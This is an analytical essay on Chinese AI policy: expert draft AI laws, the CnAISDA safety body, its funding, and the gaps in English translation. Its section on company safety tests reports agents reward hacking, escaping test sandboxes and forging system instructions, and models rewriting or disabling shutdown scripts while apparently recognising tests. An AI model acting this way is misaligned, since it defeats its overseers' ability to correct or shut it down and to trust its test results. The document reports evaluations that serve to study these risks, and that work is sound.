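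Article 95 matters more because it exempts scientific research and free, open-source AI from the whole law. One of the drafters, Han Xuzhi, defends the exemption in a 2024 journal symposium, *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* ("AI Law: Necessity and Feasibility"). He argues that university laboratories would otherwise have to carry out risk assessments meant for companies, and that people who release open models can't control what others do with them.

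Han's second argument is a good reason not to blame a developer for every misuse, but it doesn't justify dropping the duty to test a model before release. If anything, testing matters more for an open model because nobody can recall it. Even the two coding models that CAICT rated high risk would probably be exempt from this law if their developers gave them away. The research exemption has a similar problem, because a model could escape human control in a laboratory before anyone turned it into a product.

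Zhou's team gives open-source developers a more limited exemption. Under version 2.0, someone who publishes part of an AI system's code isn't liable for the damage it causes if they clearly disclosed its function and security risks. The provider of a complete system can reduce or avoid liability only by showing that it has strict enough safeguards. This seems better than the blanket exemption in the Scholars' Draft because it rewards developers for taking precautions.

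The Nanjing University scholars' draft would prohibit some uses of AI, such as terrorism, large-scale unlawful surveillance and the manipulation of minors (Article 25), and classify others as high-risk, including AI in courts, schools, hospitals and banks (Article 26). In AI Safety in China's summary, the closest the draft comes to a rule for advanced models is a clause on systems that might cause systemic risk through abilities such as "social mobilization" or spreading content on a large scale. The clause seems aimed more at public order than at machines that resist being shut down.

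The draft led by Chen Kun is 13 pages long, compared with about 30 for each of the others. Chen wants a short basic law, with separate statutes on risk, innovation and the public sector. Such a law would be easier to keep up to date, but the later statutes would have to settle most of the hard questions.

### Who pays when AI causes harm

Zhou's version 1.0 requires developers and providers who neglected their legal duties to compensate anyone their AI harmed, unless they can prove they weren't at fault (Article 66). Zhang and colleagues put this burden of proof on companies only for critical AI (Article 85). If an AI system for diagnosing patients injured someone, the provider would probably have to prove it wasn't at fault, while someone harmed by an ordinary AI shopping assistant would presumably have to show that the provider had broken the law.

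Under Article 90 of the Scholars' Draft, anyone who builds a product on another company's foundation model is responsible for that product. Unless the model is open-source, its provider shares the liability if the provider knew, or should have known, about illegal use and did nothing. In serious cases, both groups would let regulators impose fines of up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or a share of the previous year's revenue, which is 4% in Zhou's version 1.0 and 5% in the Scholars' Draft. The Nanjing scholars also give developers, providers and users different duties, but leave much of the detail to later rules.

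### Protection for whistleblowers

In version 1.0, Zhou's team let people complain to the regulator about illegal work on listed products (Article 31) but gave them no protection from their employers. Version 3.0, released in March 2025, adds that protection in Article 70. According to AI Safety in China, it covers people who report major harms, security risks or illegal acts, such as deliberately distorting the results of a security assessment. The draft would require companies to set up internal reporting systems and government departments to open their own channels, and it would penalize anyone who retaliates.

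This is probably the most useful safety provision the team added in version 3.0. Chinese companies carry out many of their own safety assessments, and often only an employee would know that someone had changed the results. AI Safety in China notes that the provision resembles proposals in California and may be a sign that China and the United States are learning from each other.

In a later journal essay, Zhou argues that the State Council should be able to suspend the development or use of AI that could threaten human survival, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. Version 1.0 already let the regulator order a company to suspend activities that might cause harm (Article 54), but he would give that power to the central government and limit it to extreme risks.

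### Who translated the drafts

| Draft | Chinese text | Full English text | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Law 1.0 | 16 August 2023 | Concordia AI, published by DigiChina | About two weeks at most |
| Model Law 1.1 | 7 September 2023 | None known | |
| Scholars' Draft | 16 March 2024 | CSET | 47 days |
| Model Law 2.0 | 16 April 2024 | The drafters | Apparently none |
| Model Law 3.0 | 29 March 2025 | The drafters | 91 days |
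| Nanjing draft | 9 April 2026 | None known | |

DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, published the translation of version 1.0 on its website in the same month as the original. The drafters published English texts of the later editions themselves, as *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024) and *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues). In its English description, version 3.0 is still called the "second iteration", presumably because someone reused the old text.

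Version 1.1 came out three weeks after 1.0, and English speakers have a one-paragraph summary of it from the American law firm Akin Gump, *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023). Differing English titles also make it harder to follow the changes between editions. Beijing Normal University's *China Released the First "Demonstration Artificial Intelligence Law 1.0 (Expert Draft)"* describes the same document that DigiChina calls the "Model Law".

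### Whether translators prefer texts that look like law

CSET introduces the Scholars' Draft as "a preliminary draft of China's proposed AI Law". That description is misleading, because the draft is a proposal by scholars and not an early version of a government bill, but it suggests why CSET thought the text worth translating. ETO's policy database, AGORA, reproduces the translation as *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* and describes the document as "proposed" but "not yet enacted".

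Actual regulations get even more attention. CSET translated a draft regulation on ethics reviews as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* and began translating the final version after its release in April 2026. The newsletter Geopolitechs published its own full translation of the final version in *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*.

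By contrast, no English translation of the 2024 symposium seems to be in circulation, and the printed article has no English title or abstract. The contributors include Zhou, Zhang and several others who worked on the two drafts. The article is only 13 pages long, so the work of translating it can't be the main obstacle.

English speakers who haven't read it miss how much the drafters care about helping Chinese companies catch up. Zhang quotes Premier Li Qiang's remark that failing to develop is the greatest insecurity, and argues for lighter duties on companies because China is a "leading pursuer" in AI. Cheng Ying, the CAICT engineer in her group, gives a practical reason for letting developers train models on copyrighted work. She writes that Chinese companies rely mostly on foreign datasets, partly because copyright keeps them from using good Chinese sources such as CNKI.

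Zhao Jingwu, another of the drafters, and Zhou Ruijue argue that the law's primary aim should be to promote innovation, and that scholars often overlook this. They also think the risks of AI have become fairly stable and predictable. That was doubtful even in 2024, and it is hard to reconcile with the cases of deception and escape in TC260's latest framework. Readers of Article 77 alone, which discusses AGI and value alignment, would hardly guess that one of its drafters held this view.

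Zhou explains his negative list in his section of the symposium. He thinks that AI changes too quickly for fixed grades of risk, and that unclear grades would make planning harder and compliance more expensive for companies. In version 2.0, providers outside the list have to register only once they have enough users, and people who only do research don't have to register.

Some of the reasoning did reach English speakers. In the Cologne interview, Zhou's team explains in English the negative list, the liability rules and the treatment of open-source software. The team describes existing Chinese rules as "patches" that a full AI law would replace with a "tailored suit". AI Safety in China also summarised Zhou's later essay, but concentrated on his proposal to suspend dangerous AI, while acknowledging that this wasn't the essay's main subject.

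The drafters published their own translations because they wanted foreign readers, so the preference for law-like texts explains foreign translators' choices better than it explains the drafters' choices. It also doesn't explain why the Nanjing draft, the shortest of the three, has no known translation. Translators may have lost interest in expert drafts as an official law came to seem less likely, but the draft is also only six months old.

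The wider debate is harder to follow from abroad. Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024), in *人工智能立法：欧盟经验与中国路径*, draw lessons for China from the EU's AI Act and warn that treating everything as a security problem would hurt innovation. In April 2026 the World Internet Conference, a forum organised by China's internet regulator, published in Chinese and English a report on AI legislation by law scholars at Wuhan University. The English edition translates the titles of the Chinese journal articles in its footnotes, but the articles themselves are probably available only in Chinese.

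## CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) represents China in talks with the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. Eight Chinese institutions launched it in Paris in February 2025. As far as outsiders could tell that year, it had no staff or budget of its own, and it didn't test AI models as the British and American institutes do.

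At first, very little information about CnAISDA was available in English or Chinese. Its website was only in English, and Chinese social media contained just a few mentions of it.

### How it began

The British and American governments announced the first two AI safety institutes in November 2023, during a summit at Bletchley Park in England. A Chinese delegation attended and signed the summit's declaration, but China had no institute of its own. A year later, the United States convened an international network of institutes, whose ten initial members did not include China.

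DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) lists explanations that observers discussed privately. Chinese bureaucracy may have been slow, the organisers may have wanted only like-minded partners, or Chinese officials may have feared the embarrassment of founding an institute and then not getting an invitation.

Several groups in China wanted to become the country's AI safety institute. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) report in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, that Chinese panellists at BAAI's June 2024 conference were enthusiastic about a national institute. Over the next few months, institutes opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese AI safety institute. That September, Zeng Yi, who had already announced his own "Chinese AI Safety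 Network", showed a slide about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" in a speech at the United Nations. Rumours of an official launch continued for the rest of the year.

CnAISDA finally launched on 11 February 2025, at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. A vice premier led the Chinese government's delegation, but it kept a low profile, according to an attendee's account in Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*.

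CnAISDA's founders settled the competition by including most of the main contenders. The members are Tsinghua University, Peking University, BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and two bodies under the industry ministry: CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID). Singer and colleagues think a coalition suited the government because it didn't have to pick a winner. The new institutes in Beijing and Shanghai aren't members, but Zeng, who runs the Beijing one, also works at the Institute of Automation.

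CCID differs from the rest of the group in that it had done little work on AI policy. It coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the semiconductor industry's association. Singer and colleagues suggest that it might provide administrative support, or represent the interests of industrial development in a group otherwise made up of people who work on safety.

### Who leads it

CnAISDA named no director when it launched. Its website listed ten experts without describing what any of them did, and gave an address and phone number at Tsinghua.

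CnAISDA's most visible figure is Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). She introduced it to English-speaking readers in an op-ed in the *South China Morning Post*, although CnAISDA's website still didn't mention her in June 2025. In the same op-ed, she defended open-source AI, a field in which Chinese companies are strong, against the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's warning that it could lead to catastrophe. She conceded that open models may be easier to misuse, but argued that their transparency makes problems easier to find.

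Andrew Yao gives CnAISDA scientific authority. He told a Shanghai audience in 2024 that people had found a way to create "a new species" far more powerful than themselves, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Xue Lan, the third leading figure, advises the State Council. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a later article in AI Frontiers by the same three researchers, also names Zhou Bowen, Zeng, Wei Kai of CAICT and Xu Wei of Tsinghua among the leaders.

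Yao, Xue and Zeng had all warned publicly about extreme risks before CnAISDA existed, so their concern is probably sincere. The government may have supported them for a different reason. Singer and colleagues think it mainly wanted a place in international discussions.

### Two names, in a different order

CnAISDA's Chinese name is 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, literally "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The English name puts safety before development, replaces "network" with "association" and drops "research".

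Singer and colleagues suggest that the English word order emphasizes safety to foreign audiences, while the Chinese order keeps development first at home. That seems plausible, though a Chinese institution would naturally put development first, since balancing development and *anquan* is one of Xi's main themes and the phrase is familiar. The English order needs more explanation because it departs from that phrase. "Association" may simply prevent confusion with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

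The statement that CnAISDA presented at its launch differs between the two languages in a similar way. The Chinese text mentions countries' willingness to cooperate on "AI development and safety governance", while the English has "AI safety and governance". The English also proposes "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that could threaten human existence, which is slightly firmer than the Chinese request for early warnings because someone has to define a threshold in advance. But the Chinese text also mentions catastrophic and existential risks, so CnAISDA didn't add that concern just for foreign readers.

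The names make CnAISDA harder to search for. Fu's op-ed calls the organisation a "Network", and an older website has the same Chinese name but uses the English name "China AI Development and Safety Network". DigiChina found that the Internet Archive first saved that website in September 2024, and that the site listed no people or organisations. Anyone who found it first could easily have mistaken it for CnAISDA's own site.

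### How researchers reconstructed its origins

DigiChina published its account on 6 February 2025, five days before the launch. Its researchers read CnAISDA's website, where many links didn't work, and searched Chinese social media. The official programme of side events in Paris was more useful, because it described CnAISDA as "the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute". The researchers guessed from the list of speakers that Yao and Xue would be important. They could establish who the members were, but not who was in charge or what the organisation would do.

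The Carnegie paper came out four months later. Singer and colleagues conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed hundreds of Chinese-language news reports and Party documents. This let them describe the rival bids of 2024, for which there was only scattered public evidence, but they couldn't establish exactly how CnAISDA was related to the government.

Other English-language writers still rely on this work. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a report by MIRI, an American nonprofit that warns about superintelligent AI, cites the Carnegie paper and CnAISDA's own "About Us" page. No Chinese document covered most of what English speakers wanted to know about CnAISDA, so someone had to ask people directly.

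### What it does

In June 2025, Singer and colleagues found that CnAISDA existed mainly to speak for China abroad, and also to advise the government. They saw few signs that it would test models or carry out other work inside China. Three of its members (CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI) were already testing models before it existed. The British institute, by comparison, started with £50 million a year and had more than 100 full-time staff.

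At the World AI Conference in July 2025, CnAISDA organised a three-hour session on development and safety. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, it was the first main session at the conference to focus explicitly on AI safety. An official from the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency, said there that several institutions had founded CnAISDA "with the support of the government". No official had confirmed this in public before. But when AI Frontiers published its article later that year, CnAISDA still had no dedicated staff, budget or Chinese-language website.

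By July 2026 CnAISDA was paying more attention to testing. It held a closed workshop in Shanghai on evaluation, standards and critical infrastructure, with more than 70 participants, including members of British, American and Indian delegations. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) describes the programme. Yao presented Tsinghua's work on safety benchmarks and automated evaluation, and named misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion" as three kinds of risk. A researcher from Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a model for grading how mature an organisation's safety practices are.

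According to the same notice, CnAISDA will "continue to advance research on frontier AI safety evaluation". But the work presented seems to have come from its members, and the notice mentions no new staff and gives no test results. CnAISDA now does something useful by bringing testers together, but there is still little sign that it runs tests itself.

China has also created a much larger international body. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization began work in Shanghai in July, with Russia, Brazil and Indonesia among its founders. When China proposed it in 2025, two of its three goals were to cooperate on innovation and to help poorer countries benefit from AI. CnAISDA remains the more natural partner for foreign safety institutes.

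In March 2025 the United States put BAAI on its Entity List, which bars organisations under American jurisdiction from trading with it or transferring technology to it. Non-commercial contact is still legal, but AI Frontiers expects the listing to discourage it.

### Where the money comes from

CnAISDA can operate without a budget because its members already pay the people involved. Most safety work in China seems to depend on larger institutions for money in the same way, so it competes with everything else they fund.

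Nick Corvino argues in ChinaTalk in October 2026 that a lack of money holds back Chinese AI safety, particularly independent work, more than ideology does. He says independent work has "basically no money". When he lived in Beijing, he met talented people who wanted to work on AI safety full-time. His impression, which isn't based on a count of jobs, is that they had no options beyond underfunded PhDs and a handful of posts. Their families and friends presumably expected them to get what he calls a "real" job.

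He blames two laws from 2016. The Charity Law requires charities to register, disclose their finances and accept government supervision, and it places charity work under the Party's leadership. Corvino thinks the government wanted private money for schools, hospitals and poverty relief, but didn't want charities to set a political agenda. A small group with an unpopular theory about AI would not fit those aims well.

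The Overseas NGO Law restricts foreign money, so an American foundation can't simply hire a dozen researchers in Beijing. A foreign nonprofit must register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, and the public security authorities oversee the system. Corvino cites research by Shawn Shieh, who found that many Chinese nonprofits went from getting 80–90% of their funding from abroad to 80–90% from within China.

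| Figure in Corvino's article | China | United States or the West | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charitable donations in 2023 | About $21 billion | $557 billion (US) | Figures he reports |
| Share given by individuals | 22% | 67% (US) | Figures he reports |
| Share given by companies | 77% | 7% (US) | Figures he reports |
| Billionaires' total wealth | $2.2 trillion | $8.4 trillion (US) | Forbes |
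| Yearly donations to AI safety | No figure | $250–600 million (West) | His estimate |

He also predicts that the Western figure for AI safety will pass $1 billion by 2027, as the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI make more people rich.

American billionaires have about four times as much wealth as Chinese ones, but American charities receive about 27 times as much in donations, so China having fewer rich people can't explain most of the gap. Total donations aren't the main constraint on AI safety, though. Around 10% of Chinese donations go to scientific research, which would be about $2.1 billion a year, at least three times Corvino's estimate for all Western giving to AI safety. He also points out that one or two interested billionaires could fund a whole field.

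The Charity Law can explain why China has no independent movement, but it doesn't explain very well why so little private money goes to safety research at universities. Education gets 25% of donations, and a donor worried about AI could presumably endow a safety centre at Tsinghua without upsetting anyone.

### Whether people worry less

The rival explanation is that Chinese officials and the public are less worried about these risks. Corvino often hears that Chinese people are optimistic about technology and that the Party regards talk of doom as Western paranoia or a plan to hold China back. He accepts that this explanation has some evidence behind it, but thinks it leaves out the practical obstacles.

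In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing the development of the most advanced AI. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" and that state media called it a "Cold War playbook".

These reactions show that China rejects an American proposal to slow down, not that it is unconcerned about AI risk. In the Trivium China Podcast episode *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, the analyst Kendra Schaefer argues that Beijing takes the risks seriously but won't accept that China's own progress is the problem. Donald Trump also rejected attempts to constrain AI that month, but that doesn't prove Americans aren't worried about it.

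How companies spend their time is better evidence. Matt Sheehan says in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* that the tests Chinese regulators require take up many employee hours, the overwhelming majority of them spent on political and social content. Companies do this safety work because the state demands it. If the state cared as much about loss of control, they would probably work on that too.

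CnAISDA is a problem for Corvino's argument. The Charity Law doesn't stop a Chinese ministry from funding an institute, and the Chinese government could easily afford the £50 million a year that the British institute started with. It had not provided such funding by late 2025, which suggests that testing for extreme risks wasn't a high priority. Corvino's argument explains the missing nonprofits well, but the state's own institutions seem to lack money mostly because of what officials care about.

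### Who is paid to write for foreigners

Some people in this system, mostly at universities, do write for foreigners as part of their jobs. The English notice about CnAISDA's 2026 workshop credits one writer and two reviewers. CISS, Fu's centre at Tsinghua, published *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) in Chinese and English. It grew out of talks with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. According to the Chinese edition, there have been 14 rounds of these talks since October 2019. At Fudan University, Yao Xu led the team behind *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (2026), also published in both languages, for the World AI Conference. The Chinese edition lists 13 contributors, eight of them research assistants.

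Most of this English writing supports diplomacy by informing foreigners about a conference or setting out a Chinese position before a dialogue. That has some value, but readers can't learn from it what is in a CAICT report or what legal scholars are arguing about in Chinese journals. CnAISDA is an extreme case, since it built a website only for foreigners and put very little on it.

The commercial market doesn't fill the gap either. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* describes vendors who promise to get AI products through the government's registration process, and reports more than 6,000 approved companies. The vendors' customers need to satisfy a Chinese regulator, so the vendors have little reason to explain their work in English.

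The main exception is Concordia AI. It isn't a member of CnAISDA, but its staff briefed employees at OpenAI's headquarters in October 2026, according to *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* (Maxwell, 2026). There could be more organisations like it if foreign readers could easily pay for them. But a foreign foundation funding English summaries by a Beijing nonprofit would have to comply with the Overseas NGO Law, and Chinese donors have little reason to pay for work that mainly helps foreigners.

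## Safety tests that Chinese AI companies do not publish

Chinese AI companies rarely publish safety test results for particular models in any language, so Chinese readers usually can't see them either, though they can read CAICT's reports. People who want to know how a model behaved have to rely on what its developers mention in technical papers or on tests by outsiders.

### How SemiAnalysis counted

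SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The companies were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. The Indian Express gives these results:

| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A safety result tied to a named model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Such a result at or before launch (included in the 31) | 9 | 1.1% |
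| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

The newspaper doesn't account for the other 13 releases. Perhaps they came with some safety information but no result for a specific model.

Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) gives a fuller account of the method, in Arabic. SemiAnalysis collected 741 models meant for products and 116 research models, then searched their model cards (short documents that describe a model), release notes and technical reports. A disclosure had to include a number or a substantive finding about harmful output, privacy, refusals, dangerous capabilities or resistance to jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. General claims didn't count. For instance, DeepSeek says in a public document that it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks, but the document doesn't show how any particular model did.

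The definition is sensible, but the 3.6% is easy to misread because SemiAnalysis counted each size and version of a model separately. A company that released a model in ten sizes and published tests of only the largest would score 10%, even though the largest is probably the one most worth testing. Companies also divide their models into versions differently, so SemiAnalysis warns against using the percentages to rank companies.

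SemiAnalysis gives no comparable figure for the United States. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some major launches and would probably do better on the same count. But if the count included every minor American model since 2021, the United States might also do poorly.

The AI safety index from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, grades Chinese and American companies on one scale, though the grades cover their practices as a whole. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic came first with a grade in the C range, while Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud got grades in the D range, according to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*. None of the three had a public safety framework. The reviewers praised China's binding rules on content labels and incident reporting. *AI Safety Index* (2025) uses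 evidence up to 8 November 2025, so the grades are now about a year old.

SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests for dangerous capabilities across cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. This finding depends less on how one counts versions than the 3.6% does, and it is harder to excuse because it concerns only the companies' most capable models.

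### Tests that stay private

SemiAnalysis looked for published results, but a company can test a model without publishing anything. The self-assessments that companies do before registering their services must have produced many results. But these mostly concern political and social content, so they would be of little use in judging whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Companies may well not have tested for risks of that kind.

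Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that leading Chinese developers generally treat safety as a matter of complying with rules and not as a research priority of its own. That may explain why they don't publish more safety tests, since a company with that attitude has little reason to publish more than the rules require. SemiAnalysis notes that China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users. They don't require developers to assess a model according to its capabilities or to publish the assessment. CAICT's results are no substitute for company reports because they are mostly anonymous.

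English-speaking readers may still miss a little because of language. When Z.ai announced its GLM-5.3 model in August 2026, a considerable part of the Chinese version of the announcement dealt with safety and reducing risk, according to the business site Inc. Russia. Press accounts of the SemiAnalysis review don't mention which languages its researchers searched, so they could have missed some results published only in Chinese, though they are unlikely to have missed hundreds.

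### What companies admit in technical papers

Alex Colville, now an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, went through Chinese companies' technical papers in October 2026 to see what they admit about their AI agents. Many of the admissions concern "reward hacking", in which an agent finds an unintended way to get a high score. For example, an agent might look up the answers to a test online instead of solving the problems.

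Colville found DeepSeek the most forthcoming. The company reported that its model reached the code-sharing site GitHub through a route the developers hadn't blocked, tried to forge official system instructions, and brought down internal systems. Xiaomi and Z.ai also reported agents that used their network access to look for answers outside the test. Moonshot wrote that its Kimi K3 model sometimes crashed its systems in early training, but didn't mention any tendency to look for answers elsewhere. When the American start-up Frontier Security tested Kimi K3 with GitHub left open, the model went straight to it. MiniMax was the most opaque. It discussed reward hacking in mathematical proofs and chatbots, but not whether its agents tried to leave their test environments.

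An Alibaba unit compared several companies' models and found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most likely to try to leave its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 also tried. The unit's paper didn't measure whether any of the attempts succeeded. Other researchers should repeat the comparison, because Alibaba competes with Z.ai.

Companies do sometimes publish results that make them look bad. Lingua Sinica found a figure "buried" in DeepSeek's technical papers showing that jailbreaks worked on DeepSeek's model up to three times as often as on comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. DeepSeek writes its main technical papers in English, so English-speaking readers could have found the figure too.

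None of the companies reported that an agent had broken out of a properly secured sandbox or harmed anyone else's systems, and Colville knows of no outside tester with evidence that one did. This is only weak reassurance, because China's 2025 rules require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. The United States has no comprehensive public disclosure requirement either, but the public there first learned of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face from the company itself. Colville thinks a Chinese victim would be less likely to disclose an attack.

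A smaller incident in September 2026 suggests that Chinese users can sometimes force a disclosure. Developers complained online that Z.ai's coding assistant was uploading whole collections of their code to cloud servers abroad without consent. Z.ai apologised, disabled some features and released the assistant's code, according to The Indian Express' *China’s Z.ai disables AI coding assistant features after security issue*. But those users were programmers who could see what the software was doing on their own machines, and nobody outside a company can watch a training run that way.

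### Z.ai's list of software vulnerabilities

Z.ai briefly published much more than its rivals about one dangerous ability, finding security flaws. On 14 August 2026, the day it announced GLM-5.3, it opened a website listing flaws that its models had found in other people's software. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity.

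The list was evidence of what the models could do, since someone who can find a flaw may be able to exploit it, but it wasn't a safety test. A copy of the site from that day, *Z.ai Security* (2026), gives a total of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. Only 53 of the flaws were public. The oldest dated from 1981, and the average flaw had gone unnoticed for 26.6 years. The entries on the front page included flaws in the Linux kernel and Apple's Safari browser, and most had a number from China's national vulnerability database as well as an international one.

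The site had a button for switching between Chinese and English, so foreign readers could read this kind of information without waiting for a translator, which is rare. Then Z.ai took the list down. According to Colville, the company now says it will publish future findings through state vulnerability databases.

Colville concludes that the government has power over companies' channels for disclosure, since Chinese rules dictate how companies may reveal such flaws. The government may have made Z.ai remove the list, though he doesn't cite an order to do so. Z.ai also had reason to worry that details of an unrepaired flaw could help attackers, but this doesn't explain the removal very well, because Z.ai claimed that it had listed only flaws that were already public, and it could have kept the totals online without helping attackers.

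Z.ai was also unusually open about GLM-5.3 itself. It reported that the model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, compared with 78.0% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. The company held back the downloadable version for about two weeks to finish security assessments and strengthen its safeguards, according to The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*. No one had independently verified the scores at the time, and Z.ai had a commercial motive for publishing them, because a high score on a hacking test can attract security teams as well as warn others of the risk.

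### Tests by outsiders

Most leading Chinese models are available for anyone to download, so outsiders can test them without the developers' help. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, finished an assessment of Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 about three weeks after the model's release in June 2026. CAISI found that the safeguards allowed the model to help develop cyberattacks. In Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, Li Xiaojian, the head of the Beijing safety company Fangcun AI, says that international companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic also work with outside testers, but that limited access to closed models can hold independent researchers back.

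Concordia AI runs a public platform, with an English version, that monitors frontier models for misuse and loss of control. For the first quarter of 2026, it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. In August, according to the headline in *AI Safety in China*, Concordia's risk indices had risen "severalfold" and several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia had launched a new version of the platform only weeks before, so the two findings may not be comparable.

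### The assessment that DeepSeek commissioned

In November 2026, Concordia published *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, a detailed evaluation of DeepSeek's main model. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment and paid a fee that was agreed in advance and did not depend on the outcome. Concordia designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results, and DeepSeek had no right to review, change or veto the findings.

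These are good terms, but they don't make Concordia fully independent. Báo Mới's *DeepSeek lo ngại nguy cơ mất kiểm soát mô hình AI* reports that Concordia has formal cooperation agreements with DeepSeek, MiniMax and Huawei. A tester who hopes for more work has some reason to be lenient, though the results don't look especially lenient.

Concordia compared the August version of V4 Pro with the April version, with two Chinese rivals (GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3) and with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It found that the August version's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open and closed models in all five areas it tested.

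| Risk | Main finding |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Can help users find and exploit flaws, but can't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself |
| Biology | Beats human baselines on some tests, and may help with laboratory troubleshooting and interpreting DNA sequences |
| Chemistry | Knows a lot, but is behind the strongest models tested |
| Manipulation | Its covert attempts are easier to spot than the April version's, but it is still less inclined than other models to avoid persuasion on harmful topics |
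| Loss of control | Limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act secretly for long |

The model was much safer than its predecessor, but a determined attacker could still undo much of the improvement. Its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 under jailbreak attacks that adapted to its defences. Extra guardrails around the model recovered 18.2 to 47.3 points, depending on the risk, but people who download the model can run it without them.

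The model rewrote the scripts meant to shut it down in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. Concordia warns that the model often seemed to recognise this kind of test, which makes it hard to tell how it would behave in ordinary use. Concordia also saw the model search directly for answers or exploit weaknesses in the test environment, similar to what DeepSeek had admitted in its own papers.

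Fangcun got a similar result without funding or special access from DeepSeek. It tested a different model, V4.1 Flash, which disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning of imminent shutdown. The figure dropped to 2% when the instructions explicitly told the model to allow shutdown, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. This suggests excessive persistence in finishing the task more than a drive to survive. Fangcun also warned that the model often seemed to know it was being tested.

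Concordia's assessment partly fills the gap that SemiAnalysis identified by covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control in one leading Chinese model. But it came out more than three months after the model was released. Tencent, by contrast, had Fangcun and the Israeli-American start-up Alice review its Hy4 model before the open release. According to Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación*, such outside reviews are becoming common among Chinese developers.

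Concordia presented the DeepSeek findings in English, and newspapers soon covered them in Spanish and Vietnamese. The Chinese link on the assessment's page leads to Concordia's home page instead of a Chinese version of the findings, so the page gives English speakers better access to them than it gives people in China who use the model.

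## The newsletters and institutes that translate and summarise

Major Western news about AI appears in Chinese within a day or two, because China has many science and technology outlets competing for readers. In *What I learned from a year of translating Chinese articles about AI*, Ding (2019) called this a "language asymmetry", since English speakers learned much less about what people in China were writing. English speakers still depend on a few newsletters and institutes, several of which rely heavily on one person.

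| Effort | What it produces | Who chooses the material | Recent activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinAI | Translations and notes, most weeks | Jeffrey Ding, and his readers by vote | October 2026 |
| CSET translations | Full translations, mostly of policy documents | CSET staff, who also take requests | Work on ethics rules issued in April 2026 |
| Scout | Short summaries of articles | Editors at CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory | Still on offer in June 2026 |
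| DigiChina | Translations and commentary | A project at Stanford University | Article on CnAISDA, February 2025 |
| AI Safety in China | Digests of policy, research and events | Concordia AI's staff | 29 October 2026 |
| Carnegie Endowment | Analysis from documents and interviews | Its own researchers | July 2026 |
| China Media Project | Digests and criticism of Chinese media | Its own researchers | January 2026 |
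| AI Under Heaven | Digests and commentary | Alex Colville | November 2026 |

### ChinAI and its voters

Jeffrey Ding, an assistant professor of political science at George Washington University, translates government documents, think-tank reports, news articles and social media posts from Chinese. According to Pod Engine's *ChinAI Newsletter*, he does this because he starts from the premise that the people who know most about many of these issues are Chinese people writing in Chinese.

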